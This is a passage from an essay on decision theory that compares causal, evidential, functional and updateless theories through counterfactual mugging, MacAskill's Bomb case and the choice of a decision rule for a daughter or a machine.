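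However, a player who couldn't tell those two points apart might herself be Omega's simulation. If she cared about the real woman's money, CDT would then also recommend paying, as in Taylor's treatment of Newcomb's problem. But Nesov stipulates only that Omega can predict her, and she knows the coin landed tails. If she treats the point on tails as the start of a new game, she should keep her $100.

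The best strategy can also be defined in more than one way. In a comment on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Scott Garrabrant pointed out that a random strategy could mean choosing one complete plan at random or randomizing anew at each information set. The difference matters to the absent-minded driver, who gains from rolling a die only if he rolls again at each exit.

### Agreement about plans, disagreement about acts

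A defender of CDT can accept all of this as mathematics. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a 2021 blog post, Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if you could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that you would follow it, and "rationally implementable" if you could rationally do what it says at each point along the way. Every popular decision theory can rank plans as hypothetical options, so a defender of CDT can agree that paying is the best plan before the toss, but will deny that the woman can rationally carry it out once she has seen tails. The disagreement is over whether a choosable plan must also be implementable.

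In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski argues against reconciling the two sides by saying that UDT is about policies and CDT is about acts. Academics usually describe a decision by listing the agent's beliefs and her options at that moment. Demski calls this a decision-point, and thinks it leaves out too much to count as a decision problem. A decision problem should be a procedure that can put any decision rule into the situation and record how well it does. Omega's game does this by tossing the coin, finding out what the rule would do on tails and paying accordingly. On this view, CDT and UDT are competing at the same task, and UDT wins because it averages $4,950 while CDT averages $0.

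One premise Demski acknowledges is that we should judge a decision rule by its average performance over the whole problem. Someone advising the woman in front of Omega needn't accept that, because she now faces only one of the two outcomes.

The other premise is that Omega may fool her in its imagination. On heads, it has to imagine her seeing tails, although the coin didn't land that way. Demski discusses a stricter standard that forbids this. She would then have to allow that she might be only part of Omega's prediction, and an agent who updates would know enough to choose correctly. He prefers the looser standard because it seems to cover more problems, but says he could come to think that the two are equally expressive.

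Demski also compares an agent to an animal, whose heart, teeth and eyes serve shared purposes. He thinks an agent's decisions should likewise not work against one another. If the woman refuses on tails, she saves $100 at the cost of $10,000 on heads, so one part of the agent seems to be working against another. But he concedes much of his argument by allowing that an agent may refuse to pay Omega if she wants to do well in the real world and not in some other one. For her, which way the coin landed is partly a question about what she values. He adds that he hasn't worked out the details.

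A commenter on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* gives two other reasons for following the plan that was best at the outset. The plan is stable, in that an agent who follows it has no wish to rewrite herself or avoid evidence. It also makes sense if every possible world is real, because considering only one's own world would then be parochial.

Stability is an advantage, since before the toss a CDT agent would spend up to $4,950 on a way to bind herself to paying. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch mathematical results on when agents keep their properties over time, using several versions of UDT. But the woman facing Omega has no later self to bind. If another world contains a woman who gets $10,000 because this woman pays, paying is generous, but it does nothing for someone who wants money only for herself.

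### A coin made of mathematics

Suppose that in place of the coin, Omega uses a distant digit of pi that neither it nor the woman knows. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask her for $100, and if it is even, Omega will give her $10,000 provided she would have paid on an odd one. The digit turns out to be odd, and she checks the calculation herself.

A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but this digit could never have been even. So even if every possible world is real, none of them contains a woman who won Omega's prize on this digit. What remains is her earlier ignorance. Let *e* be the probability that the prior gives to an even digit. The policy of paying is worth

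$$10{,}000\,e-100\,(1-e)=10{,}100\,e-100$$

which is positive if *e* is above about 1 per cent. A prior that treats the digit as a toss-up makes paying worth $4,950, as before. A prior that already includes all the truths of mathematics sets *e* at 0, and UDT itself then recommends refusing. Demski accordingly counts the question of which mathematical truths the prior should include among the main philosophical problems for UDT's supporters.

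This version also shows the limits of ordinary precommitment. If the woman hears about the scheme before anyone has worked out the digit, then under CDT she should bind herself to paying. Her uncertainty comes from unfinished arithmetic rather than chance, but this doesn't change the calculation. But if she memorised the digit as a child, years before Omega thought of the game, she never knew about the scheme without also knowing that the digit was odd, so she never had a reason to bind herself.

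MacAskill suggests that a defender of CDT could assess dispositions, as well as acts, by their expected utility. That would favour a disposition to pay on digits one doesn't yet know, but not a disposition to pay on a digit one already knows to be odd, since that can only lose money. Similarly, the "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to covers this woman only if "good" means good as judged by someone who doesn't know the digit. But that is the updateless standard, which the commitment was supposed to replace with something more ordinary.

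She might still reason that paying may be worthwhile because she could have made an arithmetic mistake and the digit may be even. This treats the digit as one more observation that might be wrong. But her doubt would have to be greater than about 1 per cent to make paying worthwhile, and a second check would remove that doubt.

The forecast is also harder to make sense of. Suppose the digit really is even, and Omega has to work out what she would do if it were odd. If the bet were on a coin, Omega could simulate her and show the simulated woman a coin lying tails up. But when the bet is on a digit of pi, the simulated woman may calculate the digit and find that Omega has lied to her, unless Omega also tampers with her arithmetic. Martín Soto, who has written at length about updatelessness, points out that nobody has a principled way to decide which parts of her thinking Omega should change.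 This is the difficulty FDT already has with supposing the impossible, but here it affects the world around the agent as well as her own output.

### Which prior

The ordinary coin also raises the question of which prior to use. A July 2009 post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asks where the one-half in the calculation comes from. The woman learned from Omega both that the coin was fair and that it had landed tails. To arrive at $4,950, she has to use the first fact and set aside the second. That is natural if she imagines herself standing beside Omega just before the toss, although she was never there.

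If she goes back further, she has to consider games that nobody has offered her. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose she will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is worth an expected $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 per cent.

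One reader replied that No-mega doesn't matter once Omega has appeared, but another objected that an updateless agent can't use that fact. The agent can still pay if her prior made Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega. The arithmetic therefore depends on how common she thought various predictors were before she had met any. Few people have an opinion about that, and it is even harder to say what the probabilities should be if her prior is taken from her childhood or from some state of knowledge before any experience.

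CDT and EDT don't need this information, because they use only the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers UDT's need for it a real disadvantage. He thinks the disadvantage is small for theories that already give the agent a prior, as many mathematical models of ideal learners do. It is larger if the agent may later acquire concepts she lacked at the start, because her prior doesn't cover them.

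An updateless agent also has trouble escaping a bad prior. She can follow a policy that responds to evidence, but she picks that policy by weighing each possibility according to her prior. If the prior gave almost no weight to the world she turns out to live in, she may follow a policy that does badly there for the sake of worlds she has since ruled out. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Demski in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". The approach it describes lets the agent revise some of her starting probabilities without fully updating on everything she observes. In *Coherent Care*, Demski suggests that she could do this by keeping a prior alongside her current beliefs and letting both change.

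A bad prior can be expensive when there is more than one agent. Suppose two agents each decide whether to demand a prize of $1,000. An agent who demands it gets it if the other backs off, but if both demand it, each loses $1,000. Each agent's prior gives a 90 per cent chance that the other can foresee her policy and will back off if and only if that policy is to always demand the prize. By that prior, always demanding it is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = $800, so both adopt that policy. Each then learns that the other has adopted it too, but they both follow it anyway and lose $1,000 each.

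The best strategy for a single player therefore doesn't guarantee that updateless agents will coordinate. One participant in the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point and says they have never found a convincing argument that superintelligent agents would coordinate easily. Wei Dai titled a 2023 post "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever".

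### Versions of the agent who do not exist

Suppose the woman wants money for herself in the actual world and cares about nobody else. She accepts that the coin landed tails and that Omega isn't running a copy of her. Both sides agree that paying was the better policy before the toss and that it now costs her $100. According to UDT she should still pay, but according to CDT and EDT she should not. If UDT's defenders mean this as advice to her, the two traditions really do disagree.

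Under Demski's exception, an agent who cares only about the actual world may refuse to pay. UDT would then advise payment only to people who also care how things would have gone on heads. A defender of CDT could tell those people to pay too, provided they believed that paying made things go better there. The apparent dispute about rationality would then be partly a difference in desires. But the proposal is recent and unfinished, and it conflicts with what the UDT formula implies for an agent whose utility is simply her wealth.

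Thinking of the agent as an algorithm doesn't explain the advice to pay. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a reply to Joe Carlsmith, Soares argues that much of the oddness in these cases comes from using "you" for a single physical instance of your algorithm. That helps with Twinky and her clone, because there are two women in two cells. But only one woman is standing in front of Omega, and even if she identifies with every instance of her algorithm in the universe, paying makes none of them richer. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also treats the chooser as a computation, but it recommends refusing because it updates.

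Conversely, an agent can pay without thinking of herself as an algorithm, because using the prior is enough to make paying the right choice. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive theory, for example, recommends paying without mentioning algorithms. Resolute choice doesn't recommend paying, because the agent never made a plan.

One could say that an updateless agent counts the woman who would have seen heads as part of herself. With the coin, that means including someone who could have existed but doesn't, and with pi, someone who couldn't have existed at all. The UDT formula doesn't require this reading, because the woman can follow it and give weight to outcomes she has ruled out while believing that she is the only person involved.

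A symmetrical version of the game shows how much depends on those ruled-out outcomes. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the woman would also have paid on the other side. People who always pay gain $9,900 every time, and people who always refuse gain nothing. This result doesn't support paying in Nesov's game, because here the woman who pays also gets the prize. An EDT agent who has seen tails can take her own payment as evidence that she would also have paid on heads, and so expect the $10,000. She can pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in Nesov's without contradicting herself, because only in Nesov's would she lose money for the sake of an outcome she knows did not occur.

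## Bomb: refusing an outcome known to be better

An agent who follows the policy that looked best beforehand loses $100 in counterfactual mugging, but she loses her life in "Bomb", a case MacAskill devised and presented in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. FDT's critics and defenders have argued about the case ever since. A 2025 defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, uses it to illustrate the "implausible recommendations" that much of the criticism is about.

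A woman must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb. If she takes Left, the bomb will go off and she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice by running a simulation of her, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. He put a bomb in Left if he expected her to take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. In a note beside the boxes, he explains that he expected her to take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

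She has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will predict her behaviour again, so she has no reputation to protect. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the bomb.

### The price of a life

An FDT agent compares the two outputs of her decision function as if she hadn't yet seen the bomb. Let *e* be the predictor's error rate, and let *D* be how bad death is for her, in dollars. Her average losses are

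$$\text{Left: } eD\qquad\text{Right: } 100$$

Left is better if *D* is less than 100/*e*. With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, this threshold is $10<sup>26</sup>, about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Someone who thinks that no amount of money could make up for any risk of death will take Right, even under FDT. But people routinely accept small risks of death to save money or trouble, and if this woman does too, Left is almost certainly the right choice for her under FDT.

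FDT's advice doesn't require such a tiny error rate. Suppose she values her life at $10 million. FDT then recommends Left whenever the predictor is wrong less than once in 100,000 forecasts. If he is wrong once in a million, out of a million women who would take Left, one burns to death and the rest lose nothing, while a million who would take Right lose $100 million between them.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give her should choose the act that gives her the most. She has no probabilities left to weigh, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to choose. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy this principle, and FDT violates it.

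One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of what she sees. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. That seems right, because even if the woman thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the bomb was real, taking Left would cost her $100,000 on average if her life is valued at $10 million.

### What the simulated woman saw

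MacAskill's story leaves out what the simulated woman saw when she chose, and applying FDT requires that detail. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai distinguished between her seeing an empty Left box and her seeing a bomb in it.

The difference matters because a policy can make the choice depend on what is in the box. The average losses are

| Policy | The predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing Left empty | The predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb |
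|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | *eD* | *eD* |
| Take Left if it is empty, Right if it has a bomb | 100*e* | 100(1 − *e*) |
| Always take Right | 100 | 100 |

If the simulated woman saw an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it has a bomb. The predictor foresees that she will take an empty Left box, so he nearly always leaves it empty. If she does find a bomb, he has made a mistake, and her policy of paying $100 in that case did not make the bomb more likely. UDT therefore recommends Right when there is a bomb, as CDT and EDT do, which satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs.

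If the simulated woman sees a bomb, the same policy nearly always costs $100, because the predictor foresees that a bomb will make her choose Right. The best policy is then to take Left even with a bomb in it. MacAskill quotes no rule for what the simulated woman sees, but his argument needs her to see a bomb.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) restates the case as "Bomb*" to remove the ambiguity. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega predicted what the woman would do on seeing a live bomb in Left. The story doesn't require Omega to have simulated her. The paper also replaces the $100 fee for taking Right with a glitter bomb that would take her hours to clean up, but the structure is the same, so we can keep the fee. In Bomb*, FDT clearly recommends taking Left and burning.

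### Losing a very good bet

Abram Demski answered MacAskill by comparing the woman to a gambler who has just lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The gambler may complain that the bet looks foolish now, but it was a good bet. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, made the same point with a plane crash. It would be unfair to call the passengers morons for boarding, because they had to decide before they knew the plane would crash.

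*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) uses the same odds to argue that people who take Left almost never see a bomb, since the predictor leaves that box empty in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. It grants that a woman who does see one could save her life for $100, and says the disagreement is about her case.

The comparison shows why taking Left is a good policy, but not that the woman should carry it out, because the gambler and the passengers have already made their choices and she hasn't. A passenger who finds a parachute under his seat when the engines fail should use it, even if boarding was sensible. Demski and Vaniver need a further reason why the woman shouldn't escape the bomb, and theirs is that the predictor would have foreseen it. Having a parachute makes flying safer, but being willing to escape the bomb makes it nearly certain that there will be one.

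That is a real difference, and it explains why she would want to bind herself beforehand. But the predictor has already made his forecast, and she knows what it was. To count the danger of being foreseen as a reason against taking Right, she has to keep using the probabilities she had before she saw the bomb. Vaniver admits that this step needs justification and that the case for it hasn't been as compelling as he would like.

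An example from Bentham's Bulldog removes the bad luck. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time predicts whether you would painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. He wakes you only if he expects you to do it. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, as long as living and later losing a leg is much better than never waking. Of 1,000 people who would do it, the predictor wakes 999, and all 999 then have to cut off a leg, so the dilemma is not a rare one for people who follow FDT.

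A commenter on MacAskill's post suspected that people's reactions to Bomb depend largely on the stakes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take far greater risks for less. The commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This removes the horror and makes FDT's recommendation sound less mad, but it doesn't change the argument. The woman can see that Left will cost her $1,000 and Right $100, and FDT still recommends Left.

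Another commenter thought she should suspect that someone had misinformed her about the predictor. Suppose she began nearly sure that he was as reliable as people claimed, but gave a one in a billion chance that he was a fraud who places bombs by tossing a coin. If she knows she is the kind of person who takes Left, a bomb is about 500 trillion times more likely to come from the fraud than from a mistake by the reliable predictor. She should now be practically certain that the bomb's placement did not depend on her choice.

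FDT still recommends Left. By her prior, the possible fraud makes taking Left lose about half a cent on average, much less than the $100 that Right costs. So she burns to death, even though she now believes that the predictor almost certainly never existed. MacAskill's thought experiment rules this case out by fixing what she believes about the error rate. In any realistic version, however, a bomb would be overwhelming evidence that the story about the predictor was wrong, and an updateless agent may be unable to act on that evidence.

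### Promises and threats

Several commenters on MacAskill's post attacked Guaranteed Payoffs itself. One asked whether a person who followed it could make credible promises, since when the time came to keep one, she might be certain that breaking it would leave her better off. Armstrong pointed out that a hitchhiker who pays her driver in the city violates the principle too. Another brought up nuclear deterrence. A government that always does what is best in its present situation won't retaliate after an attack, because retaliation can no longer save anyone, and an enemy who knows this has less to fear.

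Most people who keep promises don't violate the principle. Someone who cares about keeping her word may well get the most utility from keeping it, and she may also want people to trust her next time. A promise-keeper violates the principle only if she cares nothing for the promise and will gain nothing from keeping it, like the selfish hitchhiker who will never need another lift.

Some people think that even she should pay, and they can't use Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT. This limits MacAskill's argument, since his principle also rules out leaving the $1,000 when both transparent boxes are full, which many people find sensible. But giving up the principle doesn't commit anyone to taking the bomb. A follower of Gauthier pays the driver because they made a mutually beneficial agreement. The last woman in the universe has made no agreement with anyone, so a follower of Gauthier can pay the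 driver and still take Right.

Deterrence doesn't support taking Left either. A threat to retaliate works by influencing an enemy who is still deciding what to do, and a CDT government could build a system that retaliates automatically. MacAskill's predictor is dead, so there is no one left to influence. Commitment theory would apply to the woman if she had bound herself before he made his forecast, but MacAskill's story doesn't require that she did.

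### Perhaps she is the simulation

Armstrong also argued that the woman has an ordinary reason to take Left. If the predictor simulated her reading his note, she is almost certainly the simulation. By taking Left, she causes him to leave the box empty for the real woman, who saves $100. A CDT agent could accept this reasoning because it doesn't require supposing anything impossible or influencing the past.

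But how likely she is to be the simulation depends on what she expects to do. Suppose she cares only about what happens to the real woman. If she is sure she would take Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time and the real woman sees one only once in a trillion trillion cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is sure she would take Right, both will see a bomb, and she should think she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then have an even chance of saving the real woman $100 and an even chance of burning her to death.

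So a CDT agent has good reason to take whichever option she already expects to take. Suppose she expects to take Left. If she is the simulation, switching to Right would put a bomb in Left, and the real woman is going to take Left. The absent-minded driver's habit of always turning off supports itself in the same way. Armstrong's argument therefore gives people who already take Left a reason to keep doing so, but gives no one else a reason to switch.

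Bentham's Bulldog rejects the argument for two other reasons. One is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the woman knows she isn't the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's post suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, which would rule this out. But that claim about minds is controversial, and FDT's advice shouldn't have to depend on it. The predictor would also still be reliable. An unconscious simulation that followed the same steps would falsely conclude that it was conscious and take Right. The predictor would correctly forecast Right, and the real woman would find a bomb and pay $100, just as in the story.

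The other reason is that decision theorists usually allow the agent to be self-interested. If she is the simulation, she doesn't care about a stranger's $100. Dai, who had already noticed that UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, described how a selfish agent would reason. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't affect her, because she will stop existing as soon as she makes it. If she is real, Left will burn her. So she should take Right.

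Another commenter objected that even she would want to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she hadn't in fact bound herself, and that Right was the rational choice given what she wanted. He wrote that he wasn't sure how to reply unless someone could show that something was wrong with her wanting that. This is a large concession about human agents from the inventor of UDT.

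Bomb* doesn't mention a simulation, and Omega might have predicted her choice some other way. Armstrong himself thought she should take Right if the predictor didn't simulate her and she knew he had forecast Right.

### Perhaps she is hypothetical

A LessWrong user called dxu gave a bolder answer to Schwarz, which a reader quoted to him in 2020. It was about blackmail but also applies to Bomb. When Schwarz imagines facing a blackmailer, he assumes that he is the real Schwarz. In dxu's view, he could equally be a hypothetical Schwarz whom the blackmailer imagines when deciding whether to make the threat. According to dxu, Schwarz's own decision settles which one he is. He is almost certainly real if he pays and very probably hypothetical if he refuses.

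Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and equally sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood what dxu meant but found no argument that it was relevant to a rational choice.

dxu's answer has a sensible idea behind it. A chess program has a definite reply even to positions that will never come up in a game, and someone can study that reply without setting up the board. In the same way, the woman's decision procedure has a definite response to seeing a bomb, whether or not she ever sees one, and the predictor reacts to that response. So it makes sense to ask which response would be best for her to have.

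But the fact that her procedure has a response to a bomb doesn't imply that the woman looking at the bomb might not exist. A merely hypothetical woman isn't looking at anything, and has neither a life to lose nor $100 to save. If the predictor were infallible, nobody could see a bomb and take Left, and one might say that choosing Left makes the situation impossible. But MacAskill gives the predictor an error rate, so the situation is possible even if she takes Left. dxu's remaining advice is to choose the response that is best across all the situations the predictor might have brought about, which is the updateless standard that needed defending.

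Schwarz thinks that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to the right choice in it. He would rather test decision theories by how well people do across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. By that test, the woman who takes Right does better whenever there is a bomb.

The disagreement is easy to see if the woman learns the history late. Suppose she wakes up without her memories. She sees a live bomb in one box and a $100 fee on the other, and has no reason to think that anyone made a prediction. Under every theory, she should pay the fee. Then she finds Omega's note. She learns nothing new from it about what is in either box or what will happen if she takes one, but under FDT she should now take the box with the bomb. Demski accepts this, and points out that CDT and EDT treat the two situations as the same decision problem, while for FDT they are radically different.

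### Predictors as players in a game

The July 2026 post that proposed pragmatic FDT also tried to make the advice in Bomb less shocking by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, and she sees no sign of his forecast before she chooses. In Bomb, he has to forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb, even though she may never see one. The post claims that the second kind of predictor is really another player, which turns the decision problem into a game.

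To show this, the post turns Bomb into a story about ransomware. A criminal can lock a company's data and demand $100 to release it. If the company refuses, it suffers a huge loss, but the criminal also loses, because he has wasted his effort and risks arrest. So he predicts what the company would do and attacks only if he expects it to pay. He attacks a company that follows CDT, because it would pay, and leaves alone one that follows FDT, because it would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times, he predicts wrongly and attacks the FDT company, which refuses and loses its data, but the same policy protects it in all the other cases. Players in games often accept a loss in one branch to gain in the others.

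The comparison makes the policy easier to understand, but game theory doesn't settle whether to carry it out. "Don't attack" and "refuse if attacked" form a Nash equilibrium, but the company's strategy isn't subgame optimal, because once the criminal has locked the data, refusing costs far more than paying. Game theory has its own version of the dispute between FDT and CDT, a long-running argument about whether to carry out a threat that has failed. The post acknowledges this and concludes that the word "rational" doesn't settle which side is right.

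The story also involves a criminal with interests of his own, and most readers will imagine him choosing his next victim. A company that refuses to pay may well protect others, or itself in future. In Bomb, however, MacAskill's predictor is dead and gains nothing either way, and the woman has nobody left to protect.

### Two meanings of "should"

*Bomb* is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the two traditions differ only in framing. Both sides agree that the woman wants to live and, much less urgently, to keep her money. They agree that she knows what is in both boxes, how Omega made his decision, and how rarely he is wrong. They also agree that a disposition to take Left would have been worth having before Omega made his prediction. They still disagree about whether she should take Left or Right.

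The two sides may mean different things by "should". MacAskill suspects that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. In his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best procedure for an agent to use over her lifetime, while the academic theories assess each act directly. If "she should take Left" means only that the best procedure would output Left, a defender of CDT can agree and still say that she should take Right, in the sense that Right is best for her now.

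Demski comes close to accepting two senses. His main point, he writes, is that FDT does the optimal thing in one coherent sense, whether or not one agrees with it. But he also holds that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and that the best policies should take the best actions. On his view, then, there is no separate sense of "should" in which the woman ought to take Right, whereas a defender of CDT holds that there is.

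A defender of FDT could reply that Left is the correct output, but that anyone who really sees a bomb will take Right, since Omega is almost never wrong. An agent who sees the bomb can believe this prediction about what she will do and still want to know which box to take. If FDT applies only to procedures and not to her choice, it doesn't conflict with CDT, but it also isn't a rival theory of what to choose.

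Banning the word "should" doesn't help either, because the woman still has to choose a box. So the disagreement is real if FDT's defenders mean their answer as advice to her, as most of them do.

The disagreement is about whether the agent should set aside what she has learned, and it doesn't depend on whether she is a person or an algorithm. She can believe she is an algorithm, take one box in Newcomb's problem and stay silent when her clone is in the next cell. If she follows the "timeslice" version of FDT, which first takes account of what she has seen and then compares her options, she will also pay the $100.

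## Choosing a decision rule for someone else

The woman in Bomb has to choose when it is too late to influence the predictor. Her mother might have taught her a decision rule years earlier, without knowing which problems her daughter would face. An engineer who programs a machine is in much the same position. Someone who finds FDT's advice to the woman absurd may still think FDT is a good theory to give to a child or a machine. If both traditions agree about that, their remaining dispute might be only about words.

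### News about a daughter

In arguing for FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of EDT, CDT and FDT could all agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from their children.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she follows EDT. If he knew whether she had it and she didn't know, he would hope she follows CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she follows any other theory.

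A commenter found the answer about the gene surprising, since the daughter either has the gene or doesn't, and no theory she follows can change that. MacAskill is talking about what to hope for, though, and that depends on what would be good news. If the gene makes people smoke, learning that she doesn't smoke is good news. But if a parent could choose her theory, and chose EDT to keep her from smoking, she would lose a pleasure without becoming any healthier.

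Newcomb's problem shows how much the timing of a lesson matters. Suppose the daughter will face a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, and let *p* be the probability that box B is already full. A parent who reasons by CDT would calculate:

| When the parent teaches her | Teach one-boxing | Teach two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor studies her | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| After he has filled the boxes | 1,000,000*p* | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 |

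This parent teaches one-boxing before the prediction is made and two-boxing afterward. Even then, the parent would be delighted to hear that the daughter was going to take one box, because it would mean she was probably about to find a million dollars. So everyone can welcome the news that she follows FDT without agreeing that everyone should teach it to her.

### A standard and a procedure

MacAskill uses a distinction from moral philosophy to explain the disagreement over FDT. A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes an act right or wrong, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

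Similarly, act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Someone who constantly calculates wellbeing may seem manipulative to others and do less good than someone who is kind and almost never lies. By the utilitarian standard, a person could always act rightly without having heard of utilitarianism.

The other part of MacAskill's explanation concerns evaluative focal points, the things a theory assesses. These can include acts, characters, motives, dispositions, beliefs and sets of rules. A theory can assess some of them directly and others indirectly. The philosopher Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. On his view, an act can therefore be right even when a different act would have had better consequences.

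MacAskill draws on these distinctions when he suspects that FDT is a theory of decision procedures, while CDT and EDT are criteria for acts. If so, it would be odd to compare the three as rivals. He adds that FDT would be a poor procedure, because no human brain could do its calculations at every moment. He uses rough heuristics himself and is glad not to run any of the three theories.

But theories with different focal points can still be rivals. Suppose a lie would do slightly more good than the truth, but the best set of rules forbids it. The act utilitarian, who starts from acts, thinks the lie is right, while Hooker, who starts from rules, thinks it is wrong. If FDT assesses acts by whether they fit the best procedure, it conflicts with CDT in the same way. MacAskill's distinction removes the conflict only for someone who uses FDT to rank procedures and draws no conclusion about acts.

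Demski suggests a different focal point for FDT, the output of the agent's algorithm on the inputs it has received. This concerns the best response to one situation, so it matters less that nobody could run FDT all day. It also avoids asking an agent to choose among whole algorithms. Demski says in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) that an agent can't change her whole algorithm but does control her policy. The exchange was between MIRI researchers and two philosophers then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead.

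### A good character and a bad act

MacAskill thinks academics can keep what is attractive about FDT without accepting it. He defines global expected utility theory as the view that, for any evaluative focal point, such as an act, a disposition or a rule, the right option is the one that maximises expected utility. In the causal version, Global CDT, one judges each by what it would cause. He gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting is the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This can happen if the person will face many such dilemmas, if her opportunities depend on how she behaved in the past, or if other people can tell what she is like.

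Suppose a mother is deciding whether to bring up her daughter to be honest. The daughter will one day make a single deal with a stranger, in which each of them can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gets $3,000, and if both cheat, each gets $1,000. If only one cheats, the cheat gets $5,000 and the other gets nothing. The stranger can judge her character correctly 90 per cent of the time, and he is honest only with people he judges to be honest. He moves first, but she doesn't see what he has done. If she cares only about money, the two characters are worth

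$$\text{honest: } 0.9\times 3{,}000+0.1\times 0=2{,}700$$

$$\text{dishonest: } 0.1\times 5{,}000+0.9\times 1{,}000=1{,}400$$

The daughter's character is a cause of the stranger's behaviour, so under Global CDT the honest upbringing is right. Years later she sits down to make the deal, and the stranger has already moved. Let *p* be the probability that he was honest. Her two acts are worth

$$\text{be honest: } 3{,}000\,p$$

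$$\text{cheat: } 5{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000+4{,}000\,p$$

Cheating is better whatever *p* is. If she is honest by nature, *p* is 0.9, and she gives up $1,900 by acting honestly. Under global CDT, she therefore has the right character but acts wrongly when she follows it. Similarly, an engineer designing a trading program should make it honest, even though each honest move it makes is a mistake by the standard she used to choose honesty.

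The approval also has an expiry date. If the daughter could stop being honest just after the stranger had moved, the best character for her to have from then on would be a dishonest one. Global CDT thus recommends an honest upbringing followed, if she gets the chance, by a late conversion. (Nor does it recommend paying Omega over a digit of pi that one has always known, because a disposition to do that was never worth having.)

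Parfit called cases with this structure "rational irrationality". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, as the man in his robbery example does by taking a drug that makes him immune to threats. MacAskill objects to the phrase because only the disposition is rational and only the act is irrational. This corrects Parfit's label more than his view, since Parfit also denied that an act becomes rational by coming from a disposition that was worth acquiring.

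Demski's focal point makes it harder for MacAskill to keep the two verdicts separate. Global CDT is supposed to cover every focal point, so it must cover outputs too. Demski argues that in Bomb it is best for the woman's algorithm to output "Left", because changing that output would also change what the predictor's simulation does. But the output "Left" and the woman's act of taking Left seem to be the same thing. If they are, Global CDT implies that the same thing is both right and wrong.

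MacAskill could answer that the woman's output is an abstract pattern she shares with the simulation, while her act is hers alone. He could also deny that anyone can intervene on an abstract pattern, in which case causal reasoning can't be applied to outputs. If he gives the first answer, he concedes that FDT is right about outputs, and the woman still needs to know whether to follow the verdict on her output or the one on her act.

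### What a CDT agent would choose to become

A theory is self-endorsing if someone who follows it would keep it when given a choice of which theory to follow from now on. Demski argues that followers of CDT and EDT would often switch to FDT when choosing a procedure for later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. He thinks this is a serious point against the academic theories, and that distinguishing acts from procedures clarifies the argument but doesn't answer it.

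The procedure a CDT agent would choose, which rationalists call "son of CDT", differs slightly from FDT. Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite itself on Monday and will face two Newcomb's problems later in the week. One predictor will scan its code on Tuesday before filling his boxes. The other scanned it on Sunday and has already filled his. Both are right 99 per cent of the time, and the Sunday predictor took into account that the program might rewrite itself.

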